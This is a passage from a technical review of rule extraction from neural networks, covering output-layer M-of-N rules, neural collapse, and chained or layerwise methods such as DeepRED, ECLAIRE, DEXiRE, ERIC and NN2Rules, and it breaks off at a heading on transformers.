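The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. All three have the layout described earlier, with 128 units in the last hidden layer. The first uses rectified linear functions in its convolutional layers, and the second uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers trained both end to end with labels. They trained the first three layers of the third network as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels, and then trained a softmax layer separately on top.

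In the first two networks, only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. There, rules with an average complexity of 0.087, about that of a 5-of-11 rule, disagreed with the network on 1.3% of images. The 128-unit layer just below was harder to describe than either convolutional layer, so the rules do not improve steadily with depth.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that units in the 128-unit layer have many inputs that each matter too little to be included in a rule but together affect the activation. Rules for the hidden layers could be much shorter with tanh than with the rectified linear function, for about the same minimum error. They suggest that fewer inputs are marginally relevant with tanh because it levels off.

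The published text gives the output-layer error as "0.013%", but this must be a proportion (0.013, or 1.3%), because the paper's table lists 98.7% agreement for the MNIST output layer. Odense also equates an error of 0.061 with an accuracy of 93.9%.

The researchers then extracted output-layer rules from more networks. They use the word accuracy for agreement with the network, which is fidelity.

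| Task | Units in last hidden layer | Fidelity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti Faces (40 people) | 256 | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Used-car ratings | 8 | 99.9% | 0.18 | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| DNA promoters | 25 | 99.1% | 0.9 | 96.4% | 0.06 |
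| Protein location in *E. coli* | 100 | 96.8% | 0.145 | 96.5% | 0.06 |

For MNIST, a small penalty on complexity reduces it from 0.7, roughly that of a 45-of-90 rule, to 0.06, roughly that of a 3-of-8 rule, while fidelity drops by less than one point. For used cars, the rule for each class needs at most one condition. The paper's abstract mentions rules that use as few as 3 of 128 units and often exceed 99%, but the MNIST averages suggest that these are the best cases.

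The Fashion-MNIST rules are hard to read despite their low complexity scores. With 1,024 units available, a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to a rule such as 30-of-60. Few people could use that as an explanation, even though it has the same score in the table as a 3-of-8 rule for digits.

Base rates also make low error easier to reach at the output layer, as they probably did for the bird-species formulas. A digit rule that never fires is right on about 90% of images, and a face rule that never fires is right on 97.5%. The MNIST rules at β = 0.1 thus remove about 87% of the errors that a trivial rule makes. For the first-layer unit above, the search selected a 1-of-1 rule with 33% error over the trivial rules, so the trivial rules must have had at least 33% error. The 3-of-6 rule, with 6.1% error, removes at least 82% of their errors. By this measure, that first-layer unit is not much harder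 to describe than a digit class.

Per-class averages can also hide mistakes by the rule set as a whole. If ten rules each disagree with the network on 1.3% of images, and no two are wrong on the same image, then 13% of images have at least one wrong rule.

The autoencoder showed the opposite pattern. Its 128-unit layer was easier to describe than the same layer in the other networks, and error rose significantly only when average complexity fell below 0.08. But the researchers could not find accurate rules of any complexity for its output layer. The paper's abstract still lists autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is "highly explainable". The detailed results are more reliable than the abstract on this point, because Odense repeats this finding and concludes from it that the output layer is explainable mainly because of the training procedure.

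### How training with labels prepares the last hidden layer

Short rules fit the output layer better because the network's prediction is naturally yes or no for each class, whereas a threshold on a hidden activation can separate nearly equal values, which a rule must then distinguish. The output layer's formula is no simpler than a hidden unit's, since both start from weighted sums.

The inputs to the output layer are also special, because training with labels arranges them by class. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced a way to measure this. A linear probe is a separate classifier that predicts the class from the activations hₖ of one layer k:

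fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b)

The researchers train W and b for each layer and leave the network unchanged. The probe's error on new images shows how well a weighted sum can separate the classes at that layer. For ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

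Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because their only input is what the earlier layers computed. They only convert that information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio note that minimizing the training loss directly makes the classes more linearly separable at the last hidden layer, and that separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

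However, a probe measures how well a layer predicts the class, while a rule for a hidden unit measures how well the previous layer predicts that unit. The two measures are the same only at the output layer. The poor rules for the 128-unit layer therefore don't mean that the layers below it lack information about digits. On MNIST, Alain and Bengio found that even probes on an untrained network reached an error of about 2%.

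### Neural collapse

A linear classifier can separate classes even when the representations within each class are widely spread out, but training often goes further and gathers each class into a tight cluster. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image data sets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They continued long after the networks stopped making mistakes on the training images, and observed four changes in the last hidden layer and the output weights. Let μ_c be the average representation of class c, μ the average over all classes, and K the number of classes.

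1. The representations of training images in a class converge to their class mean μ_c.
2. The centred means μ_c − μ become equally long and point as far apart as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which for ten classes means an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The output weights w_c become proportional to μ_c − μ.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

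The last change follows from the others under standard assumptions about the output weights. The squared distance from a representation h to a class mean is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2(h − μ)·(μ_c − μ) + ‖μ_c − μ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too when the centred means have equal length. The nearest class mean is therefore the one with the largest product (h − μ)·(μ_c − μ), and that class also has the highest score.

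Neural collapse makes short rules easy to find. If collapse is complete, all training images of a class have exactly the same representation, so the last hidden layer takes only K different values on the training set, one for each class. A rule for one class can then exclude each other class with a threshold on a unit where the two representations differ. Whatever the lower layers compute, the AND of these conditions is a perfect rule on the training set, with at most K − 1 conditions, or nine for ten digits.

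In practice, collapse is a matter of degree. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), its features appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually. Collapse is a plausible explanation of the results in the rule extraction studies, but those studies did not measure it, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez presented their work before the term existed.

Collapse is also much weaker on new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the spread within classes on training and test images for several networks and data sets. The spread often shrank to almost nothing on training images, but never did on test images. The guarantee of a perfect short rule therefore applies to the training set, while the MNIST rules had to match the network on test images. A simple decision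 rule can still work on test images, since Papyan and colleagues found that the network's predictions there also differed less and less often from the class with the nearest mean.

Earlier layers show partial collapse. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that the spread within classes fell mostly in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing through the whole network. On MNIST, choosing the nearest class mean in a fairly shallow layer gave the network's answer for every training image. On CIFAR100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, this held only in the final layers, and training didn't clearly reduce the spread within classes. An output-layer rule for MNIST digits may therefore describe a decision the network had in effect reached several layers earlier.

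Theory offers some support for this gradual sharpening. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a law for networks without nonlinear functions, in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variation shrinks by a constant factor per layer. But depth can also work against full collapse. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied a simplified model in which the inputs to a stack of linear layers can take any value. With at least three layers of weights and four classes, neural collapse is still a stable outcome but no longer the best one.

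The better outcomes pack the class means into fewer dimensions. In the limit of infinite depth, the means are evenly spaced around a circle, so with ten classes, neighbouring means would be 36 degrees apart instead of 96. Garrod and colleagues also prove that in very wide networks, random starting weights lead early training towards ordinary collapse, which may explain why ordinary collapse is common in practice. The circular arrangement also puts each class at a single point, so the argument for short rules still holds, although there would be less room for thresholds between neighbouring classes.

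### Is a good fit at the output layer guaranteed?

These findings suggest an objection to output-layer rules. If training gathers each class into a cluster and leaves only a weighted sum and a maximum to compute, almost any sensible classifier will agree with the network at that point. Even a list of class means does, though it doesn't explain how the network recognises a shoe. High fidelity would then be nearly automatic and would reveal little about the particular network.

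Complete collapse would make every rule about as uninformative as the earlier "bathroom if unit 81". If every image of a class has the same representation, "unit 54 is on" can only mean that the image belongs to one of certain classes, such as 3, 5 or 8. Hui and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If its last hidden layer collapsed completely, no classifier using this layer could identify which of the ten kinds an image was more than 20% of the time.

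The autoencoder limits the objection. Its output layer also computes weighted sums and picks the largest, and the researchers trained that layer with labels, yet no rules fitted it well. The simple form of the last step is therefore not enough to make short rules fit. The layers below were trained to reproduce the image, which favours keeping details such as slant and thickness but not grouping all the 3s together. Short, accurate rules are evidence that a network's lower layers have arranged the images by class, which they need not have done.

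Even clear clusters don't guarantee short rules about individual units. Odense tried replacing a layer's units with its principal components, which are new axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If all the components are kept, this only shifts and rotates the representations, so the distances between images and the information available to a linear probe stay the same. But the autoencoder's output layer became much easier to describe, and the output layers of the networks trained end to end became hard to describe.

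Odense calls these preliminary results "intriguing, but inconclusive". The search method may partly explain them, because it ranks conditions by weight alone, while principal components can have very different ranges. If the effect is real, short rules require the differences between classes to align with individual units, which neither probes nor measures of neural collapse assess.

High fidelity is unsurprising in a network trained with labels on an easy task, but it is not automatic. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, the rules for ten kinds of room matched the network on only 46% of images, although they replaced three layers and not just the output layer. High fidelity shows that class information is concentrated in a few units, but not how the lower layers concentrated it there.

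### Rules as one part of an explanation

Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose output-layer rules as one part of a modular explanation. The rules describe how the last hidden units determine the class, and another method, such as highlighting the relevant parts of an image, describes the units themselves. Odense compares this with how people explain their decisions. We ask a driver why they stopped, but not how they recognized the stop sign. Similarly, a circle is hopeless to define in terms of pixels, but easy to define if "semicircle" is already available.

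One of the face rules shows what the first module contributes. On every image in the data set, the network predicts person 32 exactly when at least three of these five conditions hold: units 71 and 154 are on, and units 228, 238 and 246 are off. The rule doesn't use the other 251 units. Unlike a heat map of important pixels, it shows how many conditions must change to reverse the answer. If all five hold for a photograph, changing any two leaves the answer the same, and changing a third reverses it.

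However, the 100% fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers scored the face rules on the entire data set, including the images used to train the network. The comparison with semicircles also assumes that the parts are familiar, whereas "unit 71 is on" still needs an explanation of what the unit represents. The modular approach divides the work reasonably, but it uses rules for the easier part.

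### Are the hidden layers or the rules to blame?

According to the paper's abstract, the hidden-layer results suggest that rule extraction "may be impossible" as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. The experiments don't support a claim this strong, because the failure could come from the networks, the rules, or the search.

Odense shows that sufficiently long formulas made of true-or-false statements can describe any feedforward network to any desired precision, so logic itself is not the obstacle. The compact descriptions that failed allow only one threshold per unit, give every condition the same weight, and treat each unit as a separate concept. Odense expects that allowing several thresholds per unit would improve accuracy but make the rules longer.

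To check how much accuracy is lost by using only M-of-N rules, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal lists of if-then rules but is too slow for large networks. They ran both on a small network that rates used cars, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. At similar complexity, the optimal rules agreed with the first hidden layer in 93.4% of cases and the M-of-N rules in 90.3%. For the second hidden layer, the figures were 99.1% and 98.4%. The M-of-N rules made nearly 50% more errors in the first layer, although the researchers call the differences marginal.

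The comparison doesn't show what happens in larger networks, because CORELS ran out of memory even on a network with 25 hidden units that classifies DNA sequences. CORELS also works with true-or-false conditions, so it can't show how much the thresholds themselves reduce accuracy.

How well short rules fit a hidden layer also depends on the network. The same search found shorter rules for hidden units when the researchers switched from rectified linear functions to tanh, and the 128-unit layer became easier to describe when they trained it as an autoencoder. Short rules can also fit a hidden layer well, since rules described the second hidden layer of the used-car network almost as well as other rules described the output layers of the image networks.

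Odense leaves open the possibilities that abstract concepts in deep networks exist only in the final layer, that they exist lower down as patterns across many units, or that M-of-N rules with a single threshold per unit can't express them. The experiments don't show which is correct. The second possibility is plausible for the last hidden layer, because switching the axes to principal components changed the results dramatically there. The switch made little difference in the other layers, so if their concepts are spread across many units, principal components don't reveal them.

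## Chaining rules from the output back to the input

A rule such as "h1 and not h2" becomes a rule about the input when rules for h1 and h2 replace its two conditions. In a deep network, this replacement must be repeated at every hidden layer. The single-layer scores of Odense and d'Avila Garcez don't count the errors that one layer's rules pass on to the next. Other researchers have chained rules all the way back to the input, but the number of rules grows and the errors accumulate.

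### Substituting one layer at a time

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended CRED, a method for networks with one hidden layer, to networks with any number of them. DeepRED works on one class at a time:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and records every layer's activations.
2. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1".
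3. It treats each condition in these rules as a new yes-or-no question. For "h2 > 0.5", it labels every training example yes or no, then fits a tree that predicts the label from the layer below.
4. It repeats this down to the input.
5. It merges the rules from the top down, replacing each condition with the rules for it. After every replacement, it deletes contradictions and redundant conditions.

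Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, a number x and a letter y, which can be a, b or c. Suppose the trees give these rules for the two conditions above:

- h2 > 0.5 if x > 0.5, or if x ≤ 0.5 and y = a, or if x ≤ 0.5 and y = b
- h1 ≤ 0.6 if x ≤ 0.7, or if x > 0.7 and y = b

Class 1 needs both conditions, so merging gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. Two of them require x to be at most 0.5 and also above 0.7, which is impossible. The other four simplify to

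- x > 0.5 and x ≤ 0.7
- x > 0.7 and y = b
- x ≤ 0.5 and y = a
- x ≤ 0.5 and y = b

The hidden units have disappeared, and the rules now mention only the input.

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five small networks, each with a yes-or-no task. They built one by hand to compute the exclusive-or of eight inputs, which is true when an odd number of inputs are on. This function is very hard to learn from inputs and answers alone, because knowing any single input doesn't help predict the answer. A tree that splits on one input at a time needs all 256 possible examples, but the researchers used 150 for training. DeepRED still extracted rules successfully, because each layer of the network computes only a small part of the function.

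The same function also shows that merging can make even an error-free chain of rules unreadable. Seven two-input exclusive-ors, arranged in layers, are enough to compute it, and each takes two clauses of two conditions, for a total of 14 clauses. The shortest merged DNF, written in terms of the eight inputs, has 128 clauses of eight conditions, one for each combination with an odd number of inputs on.

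### How fast rules and errors grow

Suppose the rule for a class has three clauses of three positive conditions, and so does the rule for every hidden unit. In a clause such as "h1 and h2 and h3", each condition can hold in three ways, so substitution turns the clause into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 clauses of nine conditions each. The three clauses for the class become 81. At the next layer down, each of the nine conditions can again hold in three ways, so each clause becomes 3⁹ = 19,683 clauses, and the whole rule becomes 81 × 19,683 = 1,594,323 clauses before any simplification.

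Nearly all of this growth comes from merging. The class rule uses at most nine hidden units, and the rules for those units use at most 81 units in the layer below. Keeping the rules for all three levels separate takes at most 3 + 27 + 243 = 273 clauses, but the reader then has to interpret up to 90 unnamed hidden units, which merging would remove.

Errors accumulate whether or not the rules are merged. Suppose a chain has five stages, and each agrees with the network on 95% of inputs when its own conditions are correct. If the errors are independent and always carry through to the answer, the whole chain agrees on 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of inputs. Real chains can do better, because when one clause of an OR is wrong, another may still make the OR true. They can also do worse, because a stage usually passes on several conditions. If nine conditions are each right on 95% of inputs, independently,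 all nine are right on about 63%.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size and fidelity of extracted rule sets on six tasks. They compared four methods: DeepRED with a newer tree learner, REM-D, their own method ECLAIRE, and a decision tree fitted only to the inputs and the network's answers. REM-D is a later version of DeepRED that, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain, merges rules as soon as it generates them. The table gives average fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

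| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Tree on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
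| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| 26 letters | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

On the letters, DeepRED and REM-D did no better than guessing, though each produced more than 13,000 rules. Most settings took over six hours on the larger tasks, so the researchers stopped growing the trees early. For the letters, a branch could split further only if it held at least 30% of the training examples, but each letter makes up only about 4% of them. DeepRED produced few rules for MiniBooNE for a similar reason.

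The size of the merged rule sets also varied widely. For exclusive-or, DeepRED produced an average of 9,150 rules, with a standard deviation of 16,010. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to decision trees changing a lot when the training examples change a little, and to merging, which multiplies the differences.

In this version of exclusive-or, the examples have ten numerical features, but only the first two determine the right answer. Many of the DeepRED and REM-D rules nevertheless had conditions on the other eight, which would lead a reader to conclude that the network uses irrelevant features. Substitution probably introduced most of these conditions, because ECLAIRE's rules for the same network rarely included them and matched the network's answers better. The network may still have used the irrelevant features slightly, since it was right on only 96.6% of test examples.

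### Skipping the layers in between

ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication by describing each hidden layer in terms of the input, not another hidden layer. For each hidden layer separately, it fits rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. Then, for each rule, it fits a tree that predicts from the input whether all the rule's conditions hold. If the rule is "if h1 > 0.3 and h4 ≤ 0.8, then class 2", the tree predicts whether both conditions hold, and every path that leads to "yes" becomes a rule for class 2. The rules from all the layers go into one set, which decides by majority vote.

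Replacing whole clauses makes the rule counts add instead of multiply. In the example with three clauses per rule, if each clause needs three clauses over the input, a network with two hidden layers gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 rules, compared with 1,594,323. The running time grows polynomially with the amount of data and the number of layers, while that of DeepRED and REM-D grows exponentially.

ECLAIRE gains this efficiency by giving up the chain, so its rules don't describe how the first hidden layer produces the second. As Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out, the method uses the layers independently of their order, which lets it process them in parallel. Shuffling the recorded layers would still produce the same kind of rule set. The activations help ECLAIRE find rules that match the network's predictions, but each finished rule maps the input directly to a class, and the rules then vote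 on the result.

The table also gives reason to doubt that the hidden layers help much. On every task except exclusive-or, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two points higher than that of the tree fitted to inputs and answers, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On the letters, its fidelity was nearly five points lower than the tree's, but it rose from 55.7% to 64.7% when the researchers let ECLAIRE use the input as an additional layer.

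Later work suggests that the one large advantage, on exclusive-or, came from a weakness of decision trees. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaced the trees with column generation, a linear programming technique that searches many combinations of conditions while limiting the number and length of the rules. Using only the inputs and the network's answers, it found almost exactly the thresholds that define the exclusive-or task, and rules from the hidden layers added nothing.

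CGXplain begins with such a rule set and uses the hidden layers only to correct it. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict where the current set disagrees with the network, and translates them directly into conditions on the input. It keeps a translated rule only if the rule raises fidelity. Hemker and colleagues justify this caution by noting that a hidden layer can't always be described perfectly in terms of the input, so substitution introduces errors. CGXplain's rule sets had over 80% fewer conditions than ECLAIRE's and slightly higher fidelity, and it always extracts the same rules from the same network. But if no translated rule raises fidelity, as happened with exclusive-or, the explanation contains nothing from the hidden layers, and the method is "decompositional" only in that it searched them.

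### Making the layers binary first

Thresholds lose less information if the activations are already binary. *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization* (Contreras, Marini and colleagues, 2022) presents DEXiRE, a tool for networks that classify tabular data. It copies the trained network, replaces the copy's hidden layers with layers that output only 1 or −1, and trains the copy a little further. For each class, it finds the units that most often take a particular value and learns short logical rules from them. It writes the rules for the first hidden layer in terms of the input features and joins all the rules by substitution.

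| Task | Network accuracy | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE conditions | DEXiRE fidelity | DEXiRE conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 97% | 93% | 6.4 | 90% | 4.8 |
| Forged banknotes | 98% | 95% | 13.8 | 95% | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 76% | 86% | 11.8 | 90% | 8.4 |

These rule sets are easy to read, and neither method is clearly more faithful to the network's answers. DEXiRE's internal rules come from the binary copy after its extra training, and the original network's units may not follow them, so Contreras and colleagues' claim that DEXiRE explains the actual model instead of a substitute is too strong. The tasks are simple enough that about five to fourteen conditions describe the answers well, so they hardly test whether chaining works in general.

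Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, avoided the mismatch by training the network with binary activations from the start. They also chained rules from the input pixels to the output. Each of their networks has two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and an output layer, and decides whether an image belongs to one particular class. The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Dithering, a standard printing technique, first turns every shade into a pattern of on and off pixels.

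The rules for a kernel are in disjunctive normal form with up to 40 clauses, and they are applied across the image as the kernel is. Each condition refers to a position within the kernel's window, such as "the top left pixel is on", so the length of the rules depends on the size of the window rather than the size of the image. Pooling needs no approximation because it keeps the largest value in each region, and the largest of several binary values is their OR.

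DeepRED fits every tree to the network's true activations, so errors in one rule affect other rules only after merging. Burkhardt and colleagues instead train each layer's rules with the output of the previous layer's rules as input and the network's activations as the target. Later rules can then learn to correct some of the earlier errors.

Their chains matched the network's answers better than rules learned from only the pixels and those answers on all three image datasets, with the largest advantage on CIFAR10, the hardest. These results support looking inside the network more strongly than the tabular results do, because the improvement appeared with both the researchers' own rule learner and decision trees. The chains were still less accurate than the networks, even though the networks had only two convolutional layers and used binary activations, which suit rules.

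The formulas are also hard to read as rules. Formulas with few clauses often depended on single pixels, which help separate the classes but mean little to a person. Burkhardt and colleagues therefore allowed many clauses and added them up into a picture that shows the outline of a digit or a shoe. The picture is easy to understand, but it no longer shows which conditions must hold together.

### ERIC and the layers of VGG16

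Townsend and colleagues applied chained rules to a much larger image classifier, VGG16. They trained it from scratch on photographs of three kinds of road scene at a time, chosen from desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets, which gives ten sets. ERIC binarises each kernel at its average total activation.

It then fits decision trees to the binary values. A maximum depth limits how many conditions a rule can have, and a branch stops splitting when its share of the images becomes too small. The lowest layer that the rules cover can also vary, and the layers below it stay neural.

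In the first experiment, the rules linked a single convolutional layer directly to the classes. Townsend and colleagues tried each layer from the eighth to the thirteenth and last, with tree depths from one to five. Deeper trees improved accuracy and fidelity but made the rule set longer. Higher layers generally gave better results too, though the tenth did unusually well. The tenth and thirteenth layers both feed into pooling layers, and the researchers suspect that pooling before binarisation helps.

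Averaged over all these settings, the rules were about 15 points less accurate than the network. The best setting, with the thirteenth layer and a depth of five, reduced the gap to 10 points on average. The gap depended heavily on the classes, as these test-image accuracies for four of the ten sets show.

| Classes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 196 |
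| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 127 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 197 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 181 |

In the second experiment, Townsend and colleagues chained rules across several layers for desert roads, forest roads and streets. They started with the thirteenth layer, then added rules that describe its kernels in terms of the twelfth layer, and continued down to the eighth. Accuracy fell as they added layers. The program grew exponentially, even though they had made branches stop splitting much earlier than in the first experiment to keep it manageable.

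This growth comes from the relations between kernels in adjacent layers of 512 kernels each. It can't come from multiplying out clauses, because ERIC evaluates its rules layer by layer and never merges them. Leaving a chain unmerged therefore avoids the worst growth but doesn't keep the rules short. The chain also stops with seven convolutional layers still between it and the pixels, and it skips the two hidden layers between the last convolutional layer and the output.

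Townsend and colleagues argue that the rules "faithfully represent" the network's reasoning. They reasonably point out that a rule such as "if crowd and not grass, then street" can describe that reasoning even if no person would reason that way.

Their evidence for faithfulness is weaker. They report that the rules' accuracy follows the network's across the ten sets of classes, but only when averaged over many settings. At the best setting, the correlation between the two test accuracies is only about 0.16. In the table above, the network does much better on driveways, forest roads and streets than on desert roads, forest roads and highways, while the rules do much worse. On the first set, their accuracies differ by 21 points, so the rules and the network disagree on at least 21% of the test images.

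The gap was even wider on the training images, averaging 17 points. The network classified 98% of these images correctly, a much higher share than for new images, so it had partly memorised them. The researchers fitted the rules to the same images, but the rules can't express whatever let the network memorise them.

The paper also shows three photographs that the rules and the network misclassify in the same way. The reasons given in the rules are plausible. For example, a forest road is mistaken for a desert road because of grass and too few trees. These three chosen examples illustrate agreement, but they are not enough to measure how often it occurs. ERIC's rules are a rough guide to which kernels are associated with which answers. The paper doesn't show that the network actually combines the kernels in this way, which would require changing the kernels and observing the effect.

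### Exact rules for a finished network

Binarisation makes every step of a chain approximate. *NN2Rules* keeps the numerical activations instead. A rectified linear unit outputs zero when it is off and a weighted sum of its inputs when it is on. If the inputs are categories, such as colours and sizes, the method can list the combinations that turn the unit on and the sum for each.

The paper illustrates this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Each category is an input of 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. There are two hidden units:

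n1 = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n2 = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network outputs "ripe" if n1 + n2 − 1 is positive. For a big red tomato, n1 is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n2 is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the result is 1 and the network outputs "ripe". A medium red tomato gives the same numbers. For a small red tomato, both units are 0 and the result is −1. Yellow tomatoes of any size also give −1. The complete rule list is "ripe if red and big" and "ripe if red and medium".

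In a deeper network, *NN2Rules* combines the lists of all units in one layer to obtain the lists for the next. Where two conditions can both hold, it adds the corresponding weighted sums and works out when the new unit is on. The conditions become more specific at each layer, but each step is exact, so the final list always agrees with the network.

The tested networks had two hidden layers, of six and three units, and a yes-or-no output. The number of possible inputs is the number of combinations of categories. The full lists of rules are long, but the short list keeps only rules that apply to at least one training example.

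| Task | Possible inputs | Full list | Short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity on the network's mistakes, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The method uses 12,802 rules to describe when nine hidden units predict a high income. A list of all the distinct training examples with a positive label would have only 1,793 entries. The rule list is long partly because the method makes every rule specify the features in a fixed order. This lets it combine lists quickly, but it also splits rules unnecessarily. For example, if colour comes before size, the rule "big" has to become "red and big" and "yellow and big".

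For cars, removing 19 rare rules from the list of 182 hardly makes it easier to read but lowers fidelity on the network's mistakes to 53.8%. The rules list only the cases in which the network outputs yes, so each removed rule turns a yes into a no. The removed rules cover combinations that never occurred in training, where a network is more likely to be wrong, so they are needed to understand its mistakes.

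*NN2Rules* also requires the network to have a single yes-or-no output and categorical inputs, so the researchers sorted numbers such as age into three ranges. A network that takes images of 784 binary pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the lists of rules would stay manageable at that size.

The final list would be equally exact for networks A and B from the exclusive-or example, but the intermediate lists that *NN2Rules* produces for individual hidden units would differ between the two networks. These intermediate lists describe the computation better than the final one does, but the paper doesn't evaluate them as explanations.

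### Training a network to be a formula

A different way to obtain exact rules is to train only networks that already have the form of a logical formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

When the values are exactly 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. Values in between can give surprising results. For example, if x and y are both 0.5, "x and y" is 0.

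The operations "and", "or" and "not" are all weighted sums cut off at 0 and 1, so a unit can compute them if its activation function cuts off in the same way. A unit that adds x and y with weights of 1 computes "x and y" if its bias is −1, and "x or y" if its bias is 0. A unit with x as its only input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes "not x". In general, a unit whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 computes exactly an AND or an OR of its inputs, some of them negated, if its bias has the right value. If every unit meets these requirements, a reader can combine the formulas layer by layer into one that computes exactly what the network does.

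Whole-number weights are hard to get by training, which ordinarily produces weights such as 0.37. Leandro compares three ways to force the weights to whole numbers. The first, a fast optimisation method combined with connections that skip a layer, often failed, succeeding in all ten runs on one data set and in none on another. The other two always produced whole numbers, but generally left units that aren't a simple AND or OR, so the extracted formula is again an approximation. One of these two also gave the same answer for every example on five of the six data sets.

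Accuracy was low. All six tasks have two classes, and no method averaged more than 71.4% on any of them. The only formula that Leandro counts as fully exact came from MONK-3, an artificial task about robots with different shapes and colours:

not (body shape or jacket colour)

Here "body shape" and "jacket colour" each stand for one particular value of the feature. The formula classifies 97.2% of the 432 test robots correctly. A missing clause explains the remaining 2.8% better than noise in the labels, which is Leandro's explanation. The rule behind MONK-3 also accepts robots that have a green jacket and hold a sword. Exactly 12 of the 432 robots (2.8%) meet that condition but not the formula. The formula describes the network exactly, so the network failed to learn this clause.

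That network, however, has only one block, one unit wide, and its skip connection supplies the same value as the layer it skips. The unit that joins them computes "y and y", which equals y when y is 0 or 1. The example therefore confirms that the reading works but doesn't show that it works for deep networks, which is what the skip connections were meant to achieve.

A heart disease formula that uses five of 22 features looks more useful, with 85% accuracy on about 60 patients. But Leandro selected this run as an illustration, and it can't be one of the ten runs in the paper's main comparison, because the same method scored 60% in all of those.

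This approach restricts the choice of architecture and, on these tasks, loses much of the accuracy. It also can't explain a network that someone else has already trained. *Bern2Edge* can, by training a small student network to imitate the existing one. The shape of the student's activation functions suggests where to place thresholds, and the resulting rules lose only 1.5 points of accuracy. But the rules describe the student's layers, and the original network may reach the same answers by different steps, as with DEXiRE's binary copy.

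For images, *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) avoids chaining because DeepRED takes too much computation when there are many inputs. It treats every hidden layer as a separate classifier, fits a decision tree to predict the class from that layer, and uses heat maps to relate the tree to the image. The trees stay small because none has to explain another's conditions.

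## Rules taken from one chosen layer, including in transformers

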